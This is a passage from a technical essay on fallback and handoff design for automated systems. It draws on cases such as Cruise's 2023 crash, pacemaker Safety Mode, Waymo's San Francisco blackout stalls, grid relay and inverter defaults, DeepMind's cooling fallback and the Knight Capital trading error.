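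The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. One camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software wasn't tracking her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

Pulling over would have lowered the risk for traffic behind the car, but staying still was the only acceptable choice for the person under it. The Stanford essay's definition leads to the right choice here only if "the driving environment" includes the space beneath the vehicle, which an assessor working through a list of stopping places could easily overlook.

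Under the inequality above, even a small chance that somebody is under the car can rule out moving. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, and that moving would almost certainly cause serious injury if somebody were there. With the invented figure for a slow street, moving is better only if help will take more than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Even in a highway lane, the threshold is 100 minutes. After contact with anything that might be a person, the default should therefore be to stay put until somebody has checked under the car.

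The crash also shows that the instruction "go directly to the minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. For a damaged car in a parking area, it presumably means stopping on the spot, but Cruise's car was also moving to a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian.

### A pacemaker's Safety Mode

A pacemaker can't safely stop, so its minimal-risk state has to be a simpler way of working. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a Safety Mode, which takes over after three system resets within about 48 hours. It paces only the ventricle, one of the heart's lower chambers, at a fixed 72.5 beats per minute and a high voltage. Doctors can't adjust it and can end it only by surgically replacing the device.

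Each of these settings suits a device whose memory is no longer reliable. The high voltage should make the heart respond even if the pacemaker has lost the patient's individual settings. Safety Mode uses the device's metal case as one of its two electrodes, so it still works if one of the wires in the lead has broken.

But with the case as an electrode, the pacemaker also picks up electrical signals from the chest muscles. It may register them as heartbeats and withhold its pulses. Most patients have some heartbeat of their own, but a patient who depends on the pacemaker can faint or die. Other patients need the upper and lower chambers to beat in sequence, and pacing only the ventricle can make their heart failure worse. A patient who tolerated Safety Mode well when the surgeon implanted the device may also have come to depend on pacing since then.

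A battery fault put many of these pacemakers into Safety Mode. A battery with internal voltage $E$ and resistance $R$ delivers $V = E - IR$ at current $I$. In the affected devices, $R$ had grown too high, so the voltage could drop far enough to reset the pacemaker when its radio drew extra current. After three resets, the device entered Safety Mode permanently, even though its pacing circuits could still work. Clinics use that radio to check on the pacemaker, so a routine check could trigger Safety Mode.

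The US Food and Drug Administration warned in December 2024 that some patients might need an early replacement. By early 2025 it had linked the problem to more than 800 reported injuries and two deaths. The injury count can include operations to replace a pacemaker early, even if the patient never fainted, because the agency's reporting rules count an injury as serious if it requires surgery to prevent permanent harm. The reports also don't show how many patients Safety Mode kept alive when their pacemaker would otherwise have stopped.

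This was a component fault, not an unfamiliar condition, so it reveals little about how well a controller detects the limits of its model. It does show the harm a single fixed fallback state can do when the people who depend on it have different needs. That harm is greater when the state is irreversible. Irreversibility prevents a faulty device from returning to normal operation and switching back and forth, but it also means that leaving the state requires surgery. A car can get similar protection by requiring a restart or an operator's confirmation, which takes minutes.

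### What the specification has to state

"Minimal risk" is undefined until the designer states for whom the risk is minimal, for how long, and in what surroundings. For the battery on the feeder, the instruction "ramp down to zero and open the switch" specifies none of these.

On the evening of the rerouted feed, an open switch is almost certainly best for the repair crew, because it prevents the battery from energizing the span they are working on. Nearby customers benefit too, but distant ones gain nothing. The designer may accept that, but should say so and make sure that something else, such as the control room, looks after the distant customers.

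The time limit depends on when operators are relying on the battery. If they count on it from seven to nine in the evening, zero power is harmless at five but may not be at half past seven. For each time of day, the specification should state how long the battery may stay disconnected, who has to respond before then, and what evidence they need to reconnect it.

The state is suitable only while the feeder can carry its load without the battery. As with the solar plants in the Blue Cut fire, the specification also has to limit how many batteries may disconnect at once. Disconnecting ten batteries like this one at full discharge would remove 5 megawatts of supply.

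## Handing control to a person

A battery that has disconnected itself stays disconnected until somebody decides otherwise, so even a minimal-risk state usually ends with a person. A handoff involves that person from the start. It has five steps:

| Step | Driver in a car | Operator in a grid control room |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car sounds a chime | The battery sends an alarm |
| Notice | Looks up from a phone | Spots the alarm among others |
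| Understanding | Works out what the traffic is doing and why the car asked | Reads the voltages and remembers the repair crew |
| Decision | Chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Chooses a power setting or opens the switch |
| Stable control | The car is at a safe speed and distance | The voltage has settled |

People don't always take these steps in order. A driver can grab the wheel first and work out the situation afterward, so a quick first action is weak evidence that the handoff succeeded.

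### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent. This definition excludes the time the driver then needs to reach stable control.

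Average takeover time depends heavily on who is driving. Bo Zhang and co-authors' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, probably because test drivers were already watching the road. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

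Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each participant made eight short motorway trips in self-driving mode, most of them while doing something else, such as reading a magazine or playing Tetris on a phone. Mean takeover times were between 3 and 5.3 seconds, but individual takeovers took from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds.

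At UCL, drivers using a handheld phone took an average of 4.58 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 3.18. A lognormal distribution with those values has a median of 3.76 seconds, close to the measured 3.74. Under that distribution, about 6 percent of takeovers would last longer than the 10 seconds that the rules for automated lane-keeping allow. A car at 130 kilometers per hour travels about 360 meters in that time.

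Many of the fast takeovers were poor. Only 12 percent of the UCL participants fully stopped using the handheld phone when they took over. Participants at both sites rarely checked their mirrors, and between 10 and 17 percent never reached the speed the situation called for. They knew that a request would come within a few minutes, so drivers on a long trip may well do worse. The study is less reliable on what happened after the takeover. Slowing down for roadworks took 14 to 19 seconds on average at UCL and less than 5 at Loughborough, probably more because of the simulators and procedures than the drivers.

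*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence on that last step, from 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of those, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

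Some of that decline comes from the choice of cases, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road already, and about two-thirds of those who braked or steered had begun before the assistance switched off. Even so, the danger often peaked after the driver had control, when a study of takeover time would have stopped measuring.

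The time budget, the interval between a system's warning and its limit, has to cover more than the takeover itself. Liang and colleagues compared the budgets that various experiments recommended with the takeover times they measured. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds as a buffer. If the budget is very long, however, drivers may see no problem yet and take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, though it isn't yet clear how large the buffer should be for different drivers and conditions.

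### Operators at a distance

A remote operator starts with less information than a driver. A doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a scene assumes that they will inevitably have less situational awareness than someone in the vehicle (Mutzenich, 2022). Companies publish very little about how long their own operators take to understand a scene.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, according to its letter of February 17, 2026, released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The median one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Waymo describes the average time from request to advice only as "a matter of seconds" and gives no distribution. Network delay is therefore a small part of the total, and most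 of the rest is probably the time people take to read and decide.

Waymo's remote agents take over a decision while the car keeps driving itself. The car can reject their advice, which should protect it if an agent misreads the scene. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The report also found that none of seven companies would disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

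### What a medical device has to tell its user

People who supervise automation gradually lose track of what it is doing. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) calls this "loss of situational awareness" and defines it as reduced awareness of the patient or the technology because a device makes and carries out clinical decisions. The nonbinding guidance covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, such as some ventilators and anesthesia machines.

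A device can cause this loss by working well. Suppose it keeps a patient's blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The blood-pressure alarm stays silent, so nobody notices that the patient is getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends showing the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary. A battery can hide a problem from control-room operators in the same way, by holding up the voltage on a feeder that is close to overload.

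The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Its recommendations also cover disturbances in the patient, which matters because a patient can respond unexpectedly to a drug even when every component works. A device in fallback should not make it harder for the user to take over treatment safely.

If the fallback depends on a response from the user, manufacturers should consider the user's reaction time, access to the necessary device programming, and training. A nurse who reacts within ten seconds can't help if only the physician has the password to the settings. Manufacturers should also verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. Training is harder to maintain than the other two because people lose skills when a device does the task for them, so they may need to practice manual control.

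The device should alert the user that it has entered a fallback mode and give the reason, the current mode and the information the user needs to intervene. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor can continue treatment at a predetermined level, without feedback, while it alerts the user. The user should see how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that the total stays within a safe limit.

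This design gives the user time, but how much depends on the preset level. If the device had been giving a bleeding patient three times the preset dose to maintain blood pressure, switching to the preset would cut treatment by two-thirds while the alarm was still sounding. Holding the last dose might be safer for that patient but more dangerous for one whose faulty sensor had already caused an overdose.

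### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

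They worked for several hours in this one too, and over the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. But at about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections, which made bad traffic jams worse. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to their depots.

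Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city.

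According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers, who could have told Waymo which cars to move first, had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

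At first, several outside experts suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout had knocked out the cellular network and cut the cars off from their agents. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, added that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo blames the backlog. That is consistent with the problem starting hours into the outage, but Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the response times, so outsiders can't tell how much better management would have helped.

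Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. This is a competitor's claim, but it is plausible because Tesla's service used driver assistance with a person at the wheel of each car, so no car had to wait for an operator.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a form of triage. It declined to tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

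California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, with emergency provisions starting July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The blackout was one cause of the rules, which also partly implement an older state law. They address the hold times and the blocked fire engines, but the 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, so it wouldn't have shortened the wait for a car asking its own company for help.

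### When requests outnumber the operators

A simple calculation shows how a system can cope all afternoon and fail in the evening. Let $\lambda$ be the number of requests per minute and $\mu$ the number that the operators can clear. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, then after $t$ minutes the number of requests waiting and the wait for a new one are about

$$Q = (\lambda-\mu)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{Q}{\mu}.$$

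Suppose 40 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 80 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, they pick up nearly every request within seconds. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 7.5 minutes. By then, the scene around the car that sent it has probably changed.

These numbers are illustrative and assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a fixed fleet, waiting cars don't send more requests, which limits the queue. If 829 cars would send 100 requests a minute when all were moving, the system would settle with about 166 cars stopped at any moment, each for about two minutes. That is much shorter than 7.5 minutes, but 166 stationary cars can still block many intersections. The jams may then cause more requests, and confusing scenes take longer to assess. If operators needed 45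 seconds per request instead of 30, they could clear only 53 a minute.

More staff would help, but it takes 50 operators just to keep up with 100 requests a minute, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Triage adds no capacity, but it can greatly shorten waits for the most urgent requests. If 5 of every 100 requests come from cars in the way of an ambulance and operators take those first, they wait only seconds. That leaves capacity for 75 other requests a minute, so after half an hour a new non-urgent request waits 8 minutes instead of 7.5. Operators may also need to free one particular car before others can move, since Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

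The other option is to send fewer requests. If the cars skipped one confirmation in five, requests would fall from 100 a minute to 80, which the operators could just about handle. Marking a region as blacked out works this way. The drawback is that the cars make more decisions unchecked when the traffic around them is least predictable.

All of this happens because a blackout affects the whole fleet at once. A company that staffs for average demand is treating requests as independent. Similarly, an engineer who tests inverters one at a time misses what happens when they all stop together.

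### What to do until somebody answers

Even with plenty of operators, some time passes between the request and stable control. A handoff therefore always needs a second fallback for the period before anyone answers.

In San Francisco, the second target was to stand still at the intersection, which is harmless for five seconds but a serious obstruction after five minutes. Smith argues that if a car waits for help in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't stop, level 3 may describe it better than level 4.

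Waymo already had a better second fallback for cars that lose contact with the remote agents. According to its letter to Senator Markey, such a car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But on December 20 the links seem to have worked, and the agents were busy. The car gets no answer in either case, so a timer could cover both. If no answer came within, say, 30 seconds, the car would clear the intersection and pull over. It would still need a free place at the curb, which gets harder to find as more cars look for one.

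The second target has to last for the longest plausible wait, which can be much longer than the average. Suppose a control-room operator needs six minutes to deal with a battery alarm, and a storm sets off alarms on ten batteries at once. The last battery then waits 54 minutes before anyone looks at it. During that time, it should keep its fast voltage limit active and reduce its power to a level that the feeder can tolerate for an hour. Its alarm should show what triggered the handoff, what the battery is doing now, how much charge it has, and how long it can continue.

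The battery should also stay in its second target until somebody explicitly accepts control, since an operator who silences an alarm may only want some quiet. The British simulator study offers some support. At UCL, any movement of the wheel or pedals counted as a takeover. At Loughborough, participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, and 83 percent fully put down the handheld phone first, compared with 12 percent at UCL. Loughborough participants took about 0.7 seconds longer on average. The Loughborough group was small and the two simulators differed, so the phrase may not explain the whole gap, but asking for it takes little time.

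## Returning to the last operator-approved configuration

An engineer can sometimes approve a configuration in advance, so that a battery does not have to sit waiting for an operator's judgment. The controller stores this configuration and loads it when the trigger fires, and the plant keeps working without anyone having to answer an alarm first.

Operators know the last configuration they approved, usually because they have run the plant on it. If it does harm, somebody approved it and can explain why. Returning to it also keeps the service running, which opening a switch does not. For that reason, many automated insulin pumps return to their programmed rates when glucose readings stop. But whoever approved the configuration had certain conditions in mind, and the fallback may have been triggered because those conditions no longer hold.

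### Setting groups in protective relays

A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current indicates a fault. Modern relays can store several complete sets of settings, called setting groups, and switch between them on a signal. Engineers calculate each group in advance for one arrangement of the network, such as the usual supply, supply from the other end, or running as an island on local solar panels and batteries.

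In adaptive protection, a central controller tracks the state of the network's switches and selects each relay's settings group. A relay that loses contact with the controller can keep its current group or return to a default group, often the one for the usual supply.

Suppose the default group has a trip threshold of 600 amperes. Ordinary load peaks at 450 amperes, and a fault draws 3,000 from the grid, so the threshold is well clear of both. Many relays trip faster the larger the current, and a common curve for the delay in seconds is

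$$t = \frac{0.14\,k}{(I/I_s)^{0.02}-1},$$

where $I$ is the measured current, $I_s$ the threshold and $k$ a time setting. With $k=0.1$, a fault of 3,000 amperes trips the relay in 0.43 seconds.

Now a storm cuts the feeder off from the grid and takes down the relay's communication link. The feeder keeps running as an island. Inverters can't deliver much more than their rated current without damaging their electronics, so together they feed only 400 amperes into a fault, which is too little to trip the relay. Current keeps flowing into the fault, perhaps through a fallen line that somebody could touch, until the inverters' undervoltage protection shuts them down. The whole island then loses power, whereas tripping the relay would have cut off only the faulty section.

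Lowering the default threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold has to be above the largest ordinary load and below the smallest fault current:

$$I_{\text{load,max}} < I_s < I_{\text{fault,min}}.$$

No single threshold suits both arrangements, because one requires a setting above 450 amperes and the other a setting below 400. With a default of 350 amperes, the relay would detect the fault on the island. But if the link failed on an ordinary evening, the relay would cut off customers as soon as their load passed that level.

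Engineers can avoid the problem by having the relay also measure local voltage. On the island, a fault lowers the voltage sharply, while heavy load lowers it only a little. The relay can therefore use a threshold of 600 amperes normally and reduce it to, say, 250 when the voltage falls below 80 percent of nominal. This single configuration covers both arrangements and needs no message from the control center. It takes more study, because a large motor starting up or a fault on a neighboring line can also lower the voltage.

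### Default limits for solar panels and batteries

Utilities increasingly send limits to customers' solar panels and batteries over the internet, often using the IEEE 2030.5 communication standard. SunSpec's *CSIP Implementation Guide* (2018), a profile that narrows the standard for utilities and manufacturers, sets requirements for two kinds of instruction. An ordinary control applies for a set period, and a default control applies the rest of the time.

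The Australian profile, CSIP-AUS, treats the default as a failsafe. A device applies it when the last ordinary control has expired and no new one has arrived, for example because the link to the utility is down. A device that loses the link therefore finishes the control it already has before switching to the default, so it can run on old information for as long as that control lasts. This is at most five minutes with five-minute limits, but could be a day with a schedule sent a day ahead.

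The utility can also update the default over the same link, but a device that has been offline for a year still has last year's default. The profile does not allow remote changes to the default settings of the inverter's autonomous functions, such as its automatic response to high voltage. A mistaken message can therefore set a bad export limit, but it can't change the settings that protect against its effects.

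An explainer on the profile, CSIP-AUS (2025), lists an emergency backstop as the first use case. Grid operators use the backstop to cut solar output when it exceeds what the grid can handle. An offline device can't receive that instruction, so its default output has to be low enough to be tolerable even then.

South Australia's distribution company, SA Power Networks, sets such a default for solar systems. According to its *Solar Flexible Exports*, new solar customers can choose either a fixed export limit of between 0 and 1.5 kilowatts per phase, depending on the area, or a flexible limit that the company updates regularly. The flexible limit can rise to 10 kilowatts per phase, as its *For Solar Retailers and Installers* explains. When an installer registers a flexible system, SA Power Networks gives it a default limit of 1.5 kilowatts, or zero if the company has no approval on record. Under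 the profile's rule, the system falls back to that default when the flexible limits stop arriving.

The default equals the highest fixed limit that the company now grants permanently. That is a good way to choose a default, because a limit that is acceptable all year doesn't depend on grid conditions when the link fails. By the same reasoning, areas with a lower fixed limit need a lower default. But a home that was exporting 8 kilowatts loses 6.5 kilowatts of output, or 26 kilowatt-hours over four sunny hours.

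The grid also loses supply if many homes revert together. If the utility's server failed and the last control expired at 20,000 such homes at the same moment, supply would drop by 130 megawatts. As in the Blue Cut fire, each device would be operating as configured. Staggering the expiry times or ramping down slowly would spread out the drop.

Even a cautious default can become outdated. According to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024), the company's existing arrangement during its 2021–2023 trial of flexible limits allowed exports of 5 kilowatts per phase regardless of location. Parts of the network have since been reaching their capacity for solar exports. A device still using the old limit as its fallback would export over three times as much as one using today's default.

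Manufacturers of controllers for larger plants also build in defaults. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors* describes a controller with separate settings for losing contact with the grid operator, the company that markets the power, the generating units and the meters. One option is a preset output. Separate settings are better than a single response to every lost link, since losing contact with the marketer is much less serious than losing the ability to measure the plant's output.

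In SMA's *Fallback behavior in the event of communication failure to the energy meter*, a plant controller that loses contact with the meter at the grid connection stops adjusting for the site's own consumption and applies the utility's export cap directly to the inverters' output. Suppose the cap is 50 kilowatts and the site is using 30. With the meter working, the inverters can produce 80 and export 50. Without it, they produce 50 and export 20. The owner loses 30 kilowatts of production, but exports stay within the cap however much the site consumes. SMA doesn't let owners turn this fallback off, even though they have an incentive to do so.

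### Grid agents that return to a reference layout

Transmission grids allow a more direct comparison between returning to an approved configuration and doing nothing. In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Competitors write programs that keep a simulated grid running, mainly by changing how lines, generators and customers connect to each other inside substations. Every simulation starts from the same reference topology, in which each element is on its original connection.

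Doing nothing works badly in these simulations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a policy that never acted kept the grid running for an average of 847 five-minute steps out of 8,064, or about three days out of 28. A learned agent reached 7,486. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), doing nothing lasted an average of 1,584 steps out of 6,048, and a learned agent lasted 3,884. Two agents distilled from it to make its decisions easier to interpret averaged about 4,728. If that result holds outside simulation, it is useful for fallback design, because engineers can more readily approve a policy they can read.

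Many entrants also add a rule for returning to the reference topology, the grid's original layout. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, traces the rule to a program that won both tracks of a 2020 competition, and lists 12 of the 26 solutions it compares as using it. The reasoning is that the grid is most stable in this layout. Human operators generally prefer it too, so it is about the closest thing these simulations have to a last operator-approved configuration.

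Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, compared two versions of this idea. In both, a learned agent acts whenever some line is loaded above 95 percent of its capacity. Below that, one version does nothing and the other restores the reference topology. The table gives the average share of a month that the grid survived with agents trained by PPO, a widely used learning algorithm:

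| Simulated grid | Does nothing when lines are safe | Returns to the reference when lines are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with surprise line outages | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with surprise line outages and batteries | 0.18 | 0.28 |

With two other learning algorithms, doing nothing again did better on the smallest grid, and returning did better on all three larger ones. Only the results for the smallest grid support Marchesini and colleagues' remark that doing nothing worked better than returning. Some of the differences are tiny, each figure averages five runs, and no agent kept a larger grid running for even a third of the month, but returning did better in all nine comparisons on the larger grids.

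Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, tested a more careful rule. Their program considers going back only when every line is below 80 percent of its capacity. It then simulates both staying and returning, and picks the option that leaves more spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and surviving every scenario scores 80, adding this rule raised the program's average score from 41.9 to 48.9. Replacing the program's search for switching actions with a learned agent raised the score only slightly, to 49.1.

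All these programs restore the original layout only after the danger has passed. While a line is overloaded, a search or a learned agent chooses the actions. The results therefore support returning to the original layout after an emergency, but they provide very little evidence about doing so during one, when it could easily make things worse. If a storm has taken out one line and the agent has rearranged a substation to hold another at 92 percent, restoring the original layout might push that line to 110 percent.

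Returning also takes time. Marchesini and colleagues let the program change only one substation per five-minute step, as in real operations, so undoing changes at five substations takes 25 minutes. The grid passes through four intermediate layouts that operators may never have approved.

Early evidence isn't encouraging about whether a learned model can judge when it is safe to go back. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes an agent that compares candidate actions by simulating them. Its developers also trained models to predict which candidates would leave the grid able to survive faults 40 to 200 steps later. Given one candidate that survived and one that didn't, the models ranked them correctly 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result applies only to the models and data they tried. For now, a simulated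 check like the one Lehna and colleagues use looks like a better basis for deciding when to return, provided that the simulator has the right map of the grid.

### A data center's old rules

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a fallback that had already been used in practice. A system from the AI company DeepMind took over cooling in several Google data centers. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the most efficient settings that met a list of safety constraints. A local control system checked each choice again before carrying it out.

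Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the rules and heuristics already on site. If the AI violated a safety constraint, a separate mechanism automatically moved the system to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao don't define. Having separate mechanisms seems sensible, because a violated constraint calls for an immediate, predetermined response, while an operator who is only uneasy can choose the old rules and keep the cooling running.

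Few fallbacks do as little harm as going back to the old rules did here. The switch lost the AI's energy savings, which averaged around 30 percent, but the old rules had cooled the servers before and could presumably do so again.

Returning to the old rules had two complications. The AI had learned to exploit winter weather by producing colder water than usual, so the rules could start with a plant in a condition they would never have created. The designers added a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The second complication is that a fixed rule can gradually get worse as the site changes. One operator said that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does".

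Government guidance now recommends this kind of fallback. Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) in December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as those in dams and water-treatment plants. The guidance is voluntary. It advises operators to:

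- make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds for doing so, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a safety or performance standard;
- maintain a "known good state", so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup;
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident-response procedures.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills that manual control requires, and that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate. The second warning also applies to the known good state. Suppose a plant's old rule adds 500 liters of water to a tank by running a pump for ten minutes. The plant then installs a larger pump that delivers 75 liters a minute instead of 50, and engineers retrain the AI on the new pump but leave the old rule unchanged.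 The next time the plant falls back to that rule, the pump adds 750 liters, and the tank may overflow. The mistake can go unnoticed for years while the AI works well, which is one reason to give every approved configuration a review date.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 through a software error, which it made worse by trying to go back to older code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

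Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to begin on August 1. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work, so Power Peg remained on that server.

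By then Power Peg was also broken. It had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on August 1, Power Peg ran for the first time in years and sent orders without stopping.

Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share handled by Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

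The problem was that one server had not received the latest change, so undoing the change did not fix it. A rollback is a reasonable first guess when software fails, because the latest change is so often the cause. But this one restored the old code without restoring the old inputs. Power Peg had sat on the servers for nine years without doing harm only because nothing had been setting its flag, and now customers' orders were setting it.

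The older code was just the previous version, not really a last authorized state. Knight had retired Power Peg and then altered the software around it, so nobody had approved the combination that the rollback produced. According to the order, Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The router's operators spent their time on a repair, although disconnecting it was a fairly safe null action. Disconnecting would have left some customers' orders unfilled, which is a much smaller harm.

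Knight had warning, too. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

### Whether the controller changed or the plant did

Returning to the last approved configuration is most likely to help when the controller is what changed. If a utility installs a new version of the battery's neural network on Monday and voltage problems begin on Tuesday, but the feeder hasn't changed, the previous version probably still suits the feeder. If the feeder changed and the network didn't, there is no controller change to reverse, so the approved configuration has to work for some other reason. The South Australian default works because it is cautious enough for nearly any day, and the two-threshold relay works because it responds to what it measures. At Knight, both the software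 and its inputs had changed, and reversing only one produced a combination worse than either.

A growing prediction error doesn't indicate whether the controller or its environment has changed. A log of recent changes to the controller helps, but Knight Capital's staff knew about their recent change and still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

A long record of good service doesn't by itself show that the configuration is a safe fallback, because any backup should be judged by how often it fails once the trigger has fired. Suppose the battery's droop curve has run for five years without a failure, but crews rerouted the feeder on only ten of those evenings. Even if those ten were independent and alike, the record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 26 percent when the feeder is rerouted, and if crews had never rerouted it, the record couldn't rule out any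 failure rate.

Accountability has a similar limit. The engineer who approved the droop curve is accountable for its use on the feeder as she knew it. If the controller loads the curve when the feeder is supplied from the other end, she can fairly say she never approved that use. The utility has her signature, but nobody decided to use the curve in that configuration.

The droop curve may still be a better choice tonight than the learned controller's command, but it would behave the same way if nobody had approved it. The approval could have added a check on the distant customers, but the engineer would have made that check only if she had considered this supply arrangement.

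## Choosing among the targets and putting them in order

Whether the droop curve is the right fallback at a given time depends more on the feeder, the battery and the people available than on who approved it. A designer can choose a fallback by answering six questions. The answers depend on what set off the trigger, so the designer needs to answer the questions separately for a stuck voltage sensor and a rerouted feed.

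| Question | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plant settle if left alone? | Yes: taking no action may be enough | No: something has to keep controlling it |
| How long until harm? | Hours: any target is possible | Seconds: only a target that works automatically and at once |
| Does the approval cover present conditions? | Yes: return to the last authorized state | No: a minimal-risk state with wider limits, or a person |
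| Can a person respond in time? | Yes: hand over, with a safe holding state meanwhile | No: another target has to come first |
| Can the step be undone? | Yes: take it early, even on weak evidence | No: leave it until reversible steps have failed or a person confirms it |
| Will many units revert at once? | Yes: stagger them, or choose a target that keeps some output | No: judge the unit by itself |

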